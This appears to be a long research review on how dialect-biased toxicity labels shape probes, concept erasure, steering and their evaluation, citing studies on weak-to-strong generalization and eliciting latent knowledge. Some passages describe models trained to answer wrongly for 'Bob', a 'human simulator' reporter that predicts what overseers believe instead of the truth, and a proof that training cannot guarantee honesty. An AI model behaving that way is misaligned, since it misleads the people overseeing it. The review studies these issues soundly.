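| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 90.7% | 64.7% |

(The main text of the article gives lower accuracies than its appendix, which is the source of these figures.)

The gap tripled even though the labeling method stayed the same. Accuracy rose too, presumably because dialect had become a good clue to sentiment, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the most skewed data.

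Matching the means narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy by 26 points in the most skewed subset. Some of that drop came from losing a clue that worked only in this sample, but the rest may be real damage. When 95% of the AAE tweets and 5% of the standard ones are positive, the difference between the dialects' means includes 0.9 times the sentiment vector, by the same arithmetic as before, so removing the difference also removes a lot of sentiment.

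### Nonlinear erasure

Since neural networks can recover what linear probes miss, researchers have also tried to remove everything that predicts a label. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder, a pair of small networks. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the label c. Training minimizes

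reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalizes any code that does. The measure of dependence is zero only when z and c are statistically independent, so a value of zero rules out both linear and nonlinear prediction of c from z.

Simai and colleagues prove that if a code were fully independent of the label and still allowed perfect reconstruction, it would have lost only the label. The proof assumes that the label is independent of everything worth keeping, and this assumption fails when a labeler flags one dialect more often than others. In a simulation where the label depended on one of three hidden numbers, the method still erased the label, but it also lost more of that number as the dependence grew. Thoroughly erasing biased toxicity labels should likewise remove information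 about AAE.

Two of the paper's three main tests erase "race" from tweets, but the labels record whether a tweet is in African American English or standard English, which the authors acknowledge is only a proxy for race. In one of these tests, the best of three additional classifiers could still guess the label correctly 57.3% of the time after erasure, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common label. This is good evidence that erasure removed most of the information about the dialect label, but much weaker evidence that it removed information about race.

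For toxicity, the team used Qwen2.5-7B's activations on RealToxicityPrompts. They labeled prompts toxic if the published Perspective score was at least 0.5 and non-toxic if it was at most 0.25, and balanced the two groups so that guessing would be right half the time. They also sorted the prompts into 20 topics. A prompt's topic alone predicted its toxicity label 71.4% of the time.

This limits how far any method can erase the label without losing content. If the activations still show the topic, a classifier can use it to reach 71.4% accuracy, and lowering that to 50% would require removing much of what the text is about. The autoencoder reduced accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%. Some topics surely attract more hostility, so the 71.4% doesn't measure labeling error. But if Perspective scores harmless comments about some groups, such as gay people, too high, that error also makes the topic predictive,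 and thorough erasure would remove the topic as well as the error.

### Reading too much into a passed test

The usual check on erasure is to train a new probe on the changed activations and see whether it can predict the label. If the probe is linear and uses the data from which LEACE computed its map, it has to fail. In tests by He and colleagues on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, the linear probe's AUROC was always exactly 0.5. On new photographs, small neural networks recovered the supposedly erased attribute with an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the image model.

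A stronger probe can also miss information that remains in the activations. Simai and colleagues tested a steering method from *Representation Surgery* that matches the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic activations. Afterwards, new nonlinear probes predicted toxicity with only 71.3% accuracy, about as well as the topic alone predicts it. But the change was reversible, and undoing it raised accuracy back to 84.9%. The researchers warn that too little erasure can give a "false sense of protection".

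Better probes would address both problems, but not errors in the labels. The earlier labeler catches most explicit attacks but few implicit ones. After LEACE with those labels and no noise, 99% of the variance in implicit attacks is still linearly predictable. With correct labels it would be 56%, because erasing harm in general doesn't erase the difference between its kinds. About a third of the variance in harm as a whole is also still predictable, compared with none if the labels were correct. A linear probe trained on the labeler's verdicts would do no better than a constant guess, so the developer could truthfully report that the toxicity labels were no longer linearly predictable, even though a linear probe could still identify implicit attacks almost perfectly from the activations.

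## When the same classifier finds the direction and grades the result

The developer in the last example used the same labels to erase a concept and to test the erasure. Many steering experiments similarly use the same classifier to find a direction and to grade the result, and some also use it to decide how strongly to steer.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers scored texts from RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. They computed steering vectors from 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic texts, chose the steering settings on another 100 toxic texts and tested them on 100 more. They counted steering as successful if it moved the Perspective score from above 0.5 to below it. Using new texts at each stage guards against overfitting to particular examples, but the standard for toxicity was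 Perspective's score at every stage.

Suppose Perspective's bias against African American English (AAE) has caused the vector to partly encode dialect. If two settings reduce hostility equally, the one that suppresses more AAE gets the better score and is selected during tuning. In the final test, replacing a friendly AAE sentence with a standard English one counts as a success.

Restricting what the vector can change doesn't necessarily break this loop. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) limits steering to directions associated with a list of relevant words, to keep unwanted properties out. But its experiments derive the list from the same contrasting examples, so words that the labeler wrongly treats as toxic could end up on it.

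### An error that counts as progress

The earlier example of 1,000 texts shows how much a shared error can improve a score. Suppose the texts are a model's output before steering. The labeler flags 252 of them, including 40 of the 160 harmless AAE texts. If steering leaves all 200 harmful texts unchanged and only makes the model write the harmless AAE texts in standard English, the labeler flags 8 of the rewritten texts instead of 40. The measured toxicity rate falls from 25.2% to 22.0%, a 13% improvement, even though the output contains the same harmful texts as before.

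The error matters more when steering works well. If steering makes 90% of the harmful texts harmless and leaves their dialect unchanged, the labeler flags about 106 texts, of which only 18 are harmful. Before steering, it flagged 252, of which 180 were harmful. A team trying to lower the score further would remove about 16 flags by eliminating all the remaining harm, but about 39 by turning the harmless AAE into standard English.

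If the classifier misses a kind of harm, such as polite insults, when it labels the data, it will also miss whatever remains of that harm when it grades the steered outputs.

### Labels and graders in recent experiments

The same loop can arise when a language model replaces the toxicity classifier. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered models toward twelve concepts, including joy and evil. Gemma 3 12B wrote the texts that expressed each concept and judged whether the steered models' output expressed it. The table compares this arrangement with five toxicity experiments.

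| Experiment | Source of labels | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* | Perspective | Perspective |
| *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* | Detoxify | Detoxify |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, as writer | Gemma 3 12B, as judge |
| Simai and colleagues | Published Perspective scores | Detoxify for steered text; probes trained on the same labels for erasure |
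| Cho and colleagues | Jigsaw's crowdworkers | Perspective |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Published Perspective scores | The same scores for the detector's test; a language model for steered text |

In the first three rows, the same system labels the examples and grades the result. In the next two, the labeler and grader are different systems, but both derive from Jigsaw. Only the last row has a grader that doesn't, and it does only part of the grading.

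These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each arrangement is. The problem also matters less when the main question isn't how harmful the model is, as with the test of probe evasion in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*.

### Perspective as filter and grader

Hartmann and colleagues assigned each of the 241 papers in their study to one type of use. Researchers tested Perspective as a classifier in 83 papers, used it to evaluate language models in 61, measured online discussions with it in 50, filtered training data with it in 29, and criticized it in 18.

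Hartmann and colleagues argue that the circularity starts before a model is trained. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, have scored text with Perspective and removed what it flagged from the training data. If Perspective flags too much AAE, the model sees less AAE and will probably write less of it. When Perspective then grades the model, there are fewer AAE sentences for it to flag by mistake, so the filter's errors improve the model's grade. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same tool should not both label training data and grade the models trained on it.

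The reasoning is sound, but the survey doesn't measure the size of the effect. It assigns each paper only one type, so the counts don't show how many papers used Perspective for both labels and grades. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. They also note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be no better.

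Agreement with a toxicity benchmark is weak evidence that Perspective measures toxicity, because the benchmark's labels usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A high score then shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but the scheme itself may not capture toxicity.

### A grader that changes

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that the same grader may change from year to year. Their rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, mentioned earlier, cut the number of prompts rated toxic by 49% (46% by the exact counts they give).

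They then rescored text that 37 language models had already written for HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. The new scores changed the measured share of toxic output for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Jigsaw's update also affected published comparisons of detoxification methods. UDDIA's published score for expected maximum toxicity, which is the average of the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, was 33.2%. Rescoring the same text gave 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied older methods' results from their papers could therefore have reported a large improvement that came from the update. The update also made UDDIA look more toxic relative to the other methods, and made DAPT, which continues a model's training on non-toxic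 text, look less toxic.

None of this shows which version was more accurate. The update may have removed false alarms. But a direction computed from the old labels and graded with the new scores would be judged by a different standard from the one used to find it.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend using the same version of Perspective to rescore all the text in a comparison, which will be impossible once the service closes. The archived scores can't replace rescoring because they don't cover text from newly steered models.

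To compare a new method with an old one, researchers need another grader and the old method's original output. Running the old model again may not reproduce that output. Simai and colleagues found that 232 of 1,000 continuations from an unmodified model changed when they switched to a different type of graphics processor, even though the model always picked its most likely next token.

### What human raters found in 2021

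The fullest comparison of automatic scores with human judgment is an older one. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried to make it less toxic in three ways:

- They removed training documents with Perspective scores above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents.
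- They had the model write up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or else the lowest-scoring one. To avoid using Perspective as both filter and grader, they trained a separate classifier on Civil Comments.
- They used PPLM, which edits activations to lower a toxicity classifier's score.

The methods worked very well by Perspective's scores. The original model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44% of non-toxic prompts, and all three methods together reduced that to 1%. For toxic prompts, the rate fell from 87% to 8%.

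Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per continuation. The detoxified models' average human ratings also improved, mostly in the same order as their Perspective scores. The Perspective score was therefore a reasonable guide to which methods reduced toxicity overall.

Perspective's scores were a poor guide to which of the remaining texts were toxic. After strong detoxification, people considered most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 non-toxic. This fits the example of 1,000 texts, where false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged texts as real toxicity becomes rarer. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the score further would make people judge the models any less toxic.

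Filtering also increased the model's prediction error on both AAE and white-aligned tweets, but more on AAE. Xu and colleagues found the same with other methods. C4 contains very little AAE (0.07% of documents), and even the unfiltered model had a higher error on AAE tweets (5.53 per token) than on white-aligned ones (4.77).

Human and automatic scores also differed on dialect. Welbl and colleagues had the models continue tweets in each dialect, and people rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

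| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Perspective: chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered | Perspective: chance of a toxic continuation in 25 tries | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Original | Average human toxicity rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered | Average human toxicity rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's scores suggest that the filtered model was still more toxic after AAE prompts. The human ratings show no clear difference in either model, though standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04 could hide a small one. A team that relied on Perspective might have filtered out even more AAE to close a gap that wasn't clear in the human ratings.

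The human ratings are an imperfect standard. The raters used a slightly adapted version of Perspective's own instructions and got no information about dialect, so they may have shared some of Perspective's mistakes. They agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the original model). Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity and shouldn't write reclaimed slurs, so the ratings apply to machine-written text rather than to what people say.

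They also prove that prediction error can hide serious damage. Suppose a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε. For a text of n tokens, the filter can then raise the error per token by at most

−(ln ε) / n

If the filter accepts almost all other texts but only 1% of harmless AAE texts, harmless AAE texts become nearly 100 times rarer in the output. But for a 100-token AAE text of this kind, the error rises by only about 0.05 per token. So a large rise in error on AAE is evidence of damage, but a small rise doesn't rule it out.

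### Newer human checks

Recent human evidence is more favorable to automatic graders. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) compared a safety classifier with two human annotators on responses from Qwen2-7B before and after edits to its weights that were meant to make it safer. For English, the classifier counted 84 unsafe responses before the edits and 7 after, and the annotators counted 88 and 3. The annotators confirmed the improvement and found it slightly larger than the classifier did.

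The classifier agreed with the annotators on 96% of the English responses after editing. But it flagged seven responses as unsafe and the annotators found only three, so at least four of the flags were false alarms. The same pattern appeared in 2021 on a much larger scale. The annotators were native Chinese speakers fluent in English, and the evaluation did not compare dialects.

Using the original sentence and a reference rewrite can also improve the score. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) tested this on rewrites of toxic sentences in nine languages. Scores that used all three sentences agreed better with human ratings than a classifier's score for the rewrite alone in every language except English.

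Nobody seems to have repeated Welbl and colleagues' comparison on a model steered with a toxicity direction. The closest work is the blind comparison by native speakers in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, but that project steered toward a dialect instead of away from toxicity.

### Language models as graders

A language model acting as judge can follow a more precise definition than a fixed classifier can. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the judge's instructions list profanity as toxic when it comes with a direct attack, so the judge should not flag friendly swearing that Detoxify would. *CircuitSteer* also warns that two methods can reduce toxicity equally while producing very different text, and that the averages don't show whether a model has become safer, more evasive or just less coherent.

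The judge can also misapply the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues expected the share of text expressing a concept to rise smoothly as they steered harder. When they steered the small model Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the share rose early, dipped and then rose again. They read the output and found that the early rise came from the judge counting text with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil.

The judge's instructions were part of the problem because they allowed any word linked to the concept to count, even in text that made no sense. The team wrote a stricter prompt, which required malicious harm or cruelty to be the main meaning and gave examples of sadness and gloom that should not count. This removed much of the early rise.

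The direction may have had the same fault as the judge. The team computed it by subtracting the average activation on ordinary text from the average on text about evil. Text about evil is probably gloomier than ordinary text, so the difference would include some gloom. Steering would then produce gloomy words, and a judge that scores gloom as evil would rate the steering a success. The researchers noticed the problem only because the curve's early rise did not continue smoothly, which gave them a reason to read the output.

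Replacing the judge might not have helped. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared several judges, the instruction-trained models from three developers produced similar curves, and only a small model without such training was unreliable. Agreement among judges shows that they interpret an instruction similarly, but their grades can still be wrong if the instruction is too loose.

### What a second grader adds

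Sharing an automatic grader avoids human rating, which is slow and expensive and can harm raters who read toxic text all day. It also makes methods comparable. *GAPS* (2026), for instance, applies one classifier and one protocol to the unsteered model and every steering method, so differences in score can't come from differences in grading. Welbl and colleagues themselves consider automatic scores useful for research on narrow steering methods. A shared grader may be enough to tell which method moves a model further along a given direction, provided it is a fixed copy that nobody can update.

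Some researchers add a second grader. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that its method cut toxicity by a factor of up to about eight, according to both a classifier and a language model. This agreement makes it less likely that steering merely exploited a quirk of one classifier, especially if the two graders' errors come from different sources.

Suppose two classifiers each flag 25% of harmless AAE texts. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 6% of the texts, so counting only the texts that both flag removes three quarters of the false alarms. Now suppose both learned from annotators who marked 20% of such texts as toxic, and each classifier reproduces those mistakes and adds a few random ones, for the same total of 25%. Both will then flag 20.3% of the texts. Counting only the texts that both flag now removes less than a fifth of the false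 alarms, and the rest look more credible because two classifiers agree on them.

Graders trained on different data should do better. *One Vector or Many?* supplements toxic-bert, a Detoxify classifier, with a classifier for offensive tweets, one based on ToxiGen and a commercial service. But different datasets can contain the same mistake. The early tweet studies found a bias against AAE in several collections with different annotators, so a classifier trained on tweets could repeat Detoxify's errors about dialect even if it wasn't trained on Jigsaw comments.

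## Whether a model can represent a concept better than its labels do

Detoxify learned what counts as toxic from labeled comments. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text, including friends greeting one another in African American English (AAE) and people explaining why a remark hurt them. It may therefore represent harm quite well without any toxicity labels. Labels would then be needed only to find that representation, and imperfect labels might be good enough for that.

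In the worked example of 1,000 texts, the probe is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The labeler classifies 90.8% of the texts correctly. The least-squares probe gives every harmful text a score of at least 0.87 and every harmless one at most 0.22, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it classifies all 1,000 correctly. The labeler flags only a quarter of the harmless AAE texts, and the probe cannot distinguish these from the rest, so it gives them all the same low score. It would misclassify harmless AAE texts only if the labeler flagged more than about 59% of them.

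But the probe still ranks harmless AAE above harmless standard English, so a probe can be more accurate than its labeler and also inherit the labeler's bias.

### Weak labels for a strong model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested on a large scale whether a model can outperform its labeler. They retrained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they retrained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the larger model could have done, they also retrained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

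gap recovered = (large model, weak labels − small model) / (large model, correct labels − small model)

A value of 1 means that the small model's labeling mistakes did not hurt the large model's performance, and 0 means that the large model did no better than the small model.

On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. When the labels came from the smallest model, the median recovery was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the team added a training term that rewarded the large model for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. In reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10%. Predicting what people will find toxic seems closer to reward modeling than to, say, answering science questions.

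Most of these experiments retrained whole models, but linear probes gave qualitatively similar results. In a test with photographs, Burns and colleagues took labels from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. They used those labels to train a linear probe on the activations of a newer vision model that had learned from images alone. The probe was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels. So a linear probe can be more accurate than its labels, though this one closed less than half of the gap between AlexNet and the probe trained on correct labels.

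Later theory explains some of the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error, and concludes that the weak model must already be fairly good and the strong model must stop training before it fits the weak model's mistakes. The paper also proves that, for one kind of training loss and under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak model by at least the amount they disagree, and that a strong model gains nothing if it reproduces the weak model's labels perfectly.

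### Which errors a probe copies

Two labelers with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student trained on their labels. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on a set of science questions. They first trained a labeling probe on only some of the numbers in each activation and gave the student all of them, so the student could copy the labeler exactly. The student hardly improved on its labels. Next, they took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as accurate as the first labeler's, and the student did much better than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels from a probe that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as that probe had been without the flips, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

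A little algebra shows why. Let T be 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and write the label as L = T + e. The error e is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 when the labeler is right. The weights of a least-squares probe depend linearly on the labels, so they split into two parts:

w = w_T + w_e

The first part is the probe that correct labels would have produced. The second is the probe that would result from training on the errors themselves. In the worked example, leaving out the constants, this gives

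0.81 H + 0.16 D = H + (−0.19 H + 0.16 D)

The −0.19 only weakens the harm signal and doesn't rotate the direction, but the 0.16 tilts it toward dialect. If no linear function of the activations predicts the errors, w_e is zero and the probe is the same one that correct labels would have given. Such errors don't rotate the difference in means either.

A simple probe can't copy every labeling error. An annotator's slip of the mouse leaves no trace in the activations, so such slips average out with enough examples. But a probe can copy errors that depend on dialect, because the activations carry information about it. Activations contain thousands of numbers and can also reveal many other properties, including the length of a text. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest examples, the large models learned these errors much faster than they learned the errors in labels from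 a small language model.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Some models represent the right answer even while they write the wrong one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by retraining eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but makes a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. When the questions are about product reviews, for example, the model given Bob's name calls a review positive whenever it contains any of 2,000 positive words, much as a careless labeler might call a comment toxic because it contains a swear word.

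The team trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best kind recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When the training questions were easy and the test questions hard, it still recovered 75%. The choice of layer mattered. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers, presumably because those layers prepare the output. (*MechELK* (2026) has since adopted the quirky models as one of its benchmarks.)

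These results are weak evidence that a probe can overcome bad labels, because the probes were trained on Alice's answers, which were correct. Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers and applying them to prompts with Alice. The model's output on those prompts was correct, but the probes did not follow it and evidently kept predicting Bob's answers. These models represented both the truth and Bob's rule, and the labels determined which of them the probe found.

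### Toxic text in the training data

How well a model separates harm from other things depends partly on its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They trained linear probes to predict people's toxicity labels for 8,960 statements about minority groups. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

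The difference in steering was much larger. The table shows average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for responses to prompts from the same collection.

| Steering | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model whose training data included 4chan text. Perspective produced the toxicity scores, so they include any errors it makes in scoring dialect.

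The researchers think this happens because a model with too few examples of a concept represents it with directions that it also uses for other things. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. Similarly, a model that has read plenty of friendly AAE might represent dialect and hostility with less overlap, in which case filters that remove AAE from training data would make the problem worse. Nobody seems to have tested this. Even with less overlap, a biased labeler would still add dialect to the direction.

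### The human simulator

A better model may also be better at representing the labeler. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the camera footage and label whether the diamond is still there, and the developers train a "reporter" on those labels to answer the same question from the system's internal computations. The reporter could learn to translate the system's own representation of the diamond. Or it could become what Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers as long as people's labels are correct, but if a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, only the first kind answers correctly.

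A single labeling mistake breaks the tie in favor of the simulator, because the simulator also predicts the mistaken label. Suppose a model represents both "this would hurt someone" and "an outsider would find this rude", and a crowdworker marks a friendly greeting in African American English as toxic. Only the second property predicts that label, so training pushes the probe toward it.

It is uncertain how clearly current models represent such reactions. In the weak-to-strong experiments, larger models copied fewer of their labeler's mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that their models had no particular reason to represent the mistakes of a small language model, whereas models trained on human writing may become very good at predicting human judgments. To simulate this, they added the weak model's label to the end of every prompt, which made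 copying it trivial. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the extra training term for confidence.

This warning already seems to apply to toxicity. The web is full of people reacting to other people's language, and Dorn and colleagues found that models' emotion labels for AAE resembled those of out-group annotators more than those of AAE speakers. This evidence is indirect, though, and a model can reproduce outsiders' judgments without having a separate direction for them.

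Correct labels don't fully remove the ambiguity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts can behave identically throughout training and differ later. The theorem doesn't imply that training is likely to produce the system that predicts verdicts, and it concerns training whole systems, not probes. But the same reasoning applies to two directions that fit all the labels equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs information besides the fit, such as the layer each direction comes from. This is why the difference between middle and later layers in the quirky models is useful.

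### When the model's own concept is biased

The hopeful case depends on the model's own concept being closer to the target than the labels are. This may be false for dialect, since Hofmann and colleagues found negative stereotypes in models' responses to African American English, and Phi-4's sentiment labels changed with dialect.

Good labels can correct such a bias, at least in a probe. Suppose that harm adds (1, 0) to the activation and AAE adds (0.6, 0.8). If later layers respond to the first number as a sign of hostility, the model treats all AAE as somewhat hostile. If the labels are correct and harm is equally common in both dialects, the difference in means is (1, 0), and a harmless AAE text scores 0.6. A least-squares probe trained on the same labels finds (1, −0.75), where the negative weight cancels the overlap, and the AAE text scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The probe needs the labels to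 find that weight, so a method that relied on what the model treats as hostile would keep the bias.

The training term that helped so much in the weak-to-strong experiments could make the model worse here. It strengthens the model's own predictions when they conflict with the labels, which is useful if the model is right. But if in-group annotators had correctly labeled an AAE greeting harmless and the model leaned toward "toxic", the term would push it further toward "toxic".

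### Looking for a concept without labels

If the labeler is the problem, one response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". After subtracting the average activation of each version, a linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p(yes) and p(no). Training minimizes

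[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from always outputting 0.5.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Prompts that contained wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't reduce the accuracy of CCS. However, the CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". The researchers chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them.

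Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has little to do with truth. Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question mentions a cat. If p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero and the loss is as low as it can be.

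Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training actually finds such a property. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews. CCS and two other label-free methods had separated positive from negative reviews without the added words, but now their accuracy fell to chance. The other two methods separated the prompts by the added word, and so did CCS in many of its runs. When the prompts instead included a remark that someone named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, all three methods separated them by Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce an equally clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

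In a mix of AAE and standard English texts, dialect could easily be more prominent than harm. Alice's opinion also closely resembles the human simulator, because a method that finds what some person thinks of a text has indirectly found a labeler's judgment.

Results from the quirky models partly support both sides of this dispute. CCS rarely followed the models' wrong answers, as its inventors had hoped. But in the test from easy to hard questions it recovered 54% of the gap, less than the probes with labels, and only 15% when it trained on all the examples, including Bob's. Varying the wording of the prompts also reduced the share it recovered in Mistral 7B from 67% to zero.

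### A contrast is still a definition

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, replace the labels with the model's own probabilities. They ask the model what gender a sentence indicates and compute

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

Sentences with s above 0.05 form one group, those below −0.05 form the other, and the rest count as neutral. The average neutral activation is subtracted from the activation of every sentence in the two groups. Each group's results are then averaged, weighted by s, so that sentences the model is more certain about count for more. The direction is the difference between the two averages after each is rescaled to length 1.

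In Llama-3.1-8B, scores along this direction correlated at 0.98 with s on new sentences, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary difference in means. Removing the direction halved the model's average gender bias, while removing the difference in means hardly reduced it. These results show that the method captures the model's concept of gender well. But both measures compare the direction with the model's own probabilities, so they can't show whether that concept is the one a researcher has in mind.

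The weighting could reduce some errors in a toxicity direction. Suppose a model gives the friendly greeting a 70% chance of being toxic and a threat a 99% chance. Their values of s are 0.4 and 0.98, so the greeting counts about two fifths as much as the threat. With yes-or-no labels, the two would count equally. The weighting doesn't help if the model is confidently wrong about AAE.

The method also involves more human decisions than "without labeled data" suggests. Cyberey and colleagues chose the words that count as female and male, the wording of the question, the 0.05 threshold, and the sentences, which ChatGPT had written using stereotypical adjectives. These choices suit their purpose, because they wanted to include stereotypes so they could remove them, but the same direction would be a poor measure of whether a text states someone's gender.

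CCS requires similar choices. To look for toxicity with it, someone has to write a pair of opposite endings, and a pair based on "This comment is toxic" might lead to a different direction from a pair based on "This comment would hurt the person who receives it". The first pair depends on what the model associates with the word "toxic", which probably includes how people who work with Perspective's scores often use it. Choosing the second is a decision about the target concept, just as writing instructions for annotators is.

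### When each side is right

A probe should improve on its labels when the model represents the target concept separately and the labeler's mistakes follow no pattern detectable in the activations. The mistakes of tired but otherwise fair annotators come close to having no such pattern. If the mistakes do follow a pattern, the probe may still classify texts better than the labeler, as long as the labeler is usually right about each kind of text that the activations distinguish. That may be enough for a monitor with a well-chosen threshold, but it is not enough for steering, which uses the direction itself.

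A direction is more likely to inherit the labels' errors than to avoid them when those errors follow a pattern that is easy to read from the activations, such as dialect. A more capable model doesn't necessarily help, because it may represent dialect and outsiders' reactions more clearly along with harm. Finding the concept without the labeler's judgments helps only if the model's own concept is less biased than the labels, which needs checking for AAE in particular. And if the activations lack the fact that decides whether a text is harmful, as with the message that could come from a sibling or a stranger, that fact can't be determined from the model or from better labels for the same text.

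Flawed labels may still be useful alongside correct ones. Burns and colleagues found that, on some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% after the model had been retrained on weak labels. This retraining had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but finding the direction still required correct labels.

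## How to validate the concept independently of the labeler

Labels for harm are hard to check because nobody has a perfect set to compare them with. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s with tests of traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that whenever no available standard is fully adequate, researchers have to study construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures its intended concept. The evidence comes from many comparisons, none of which is conclusive alone.

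In one of their examples, a psychologist checks whether counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of compulsive rigidity by comparing the test with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so when the two measures disagree, the error isn't necessarily in the test. Likewise, a direction that disagrees with Perspective isn't necessarily wrong.

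A measure can become better than the standard that first justified it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot. They came to trust thermometers more than touch because the readings were more consistent and physics explained why mercury expands. A toxicity direction could also become better than its labels, but testing it against more of the same labels would never show this.

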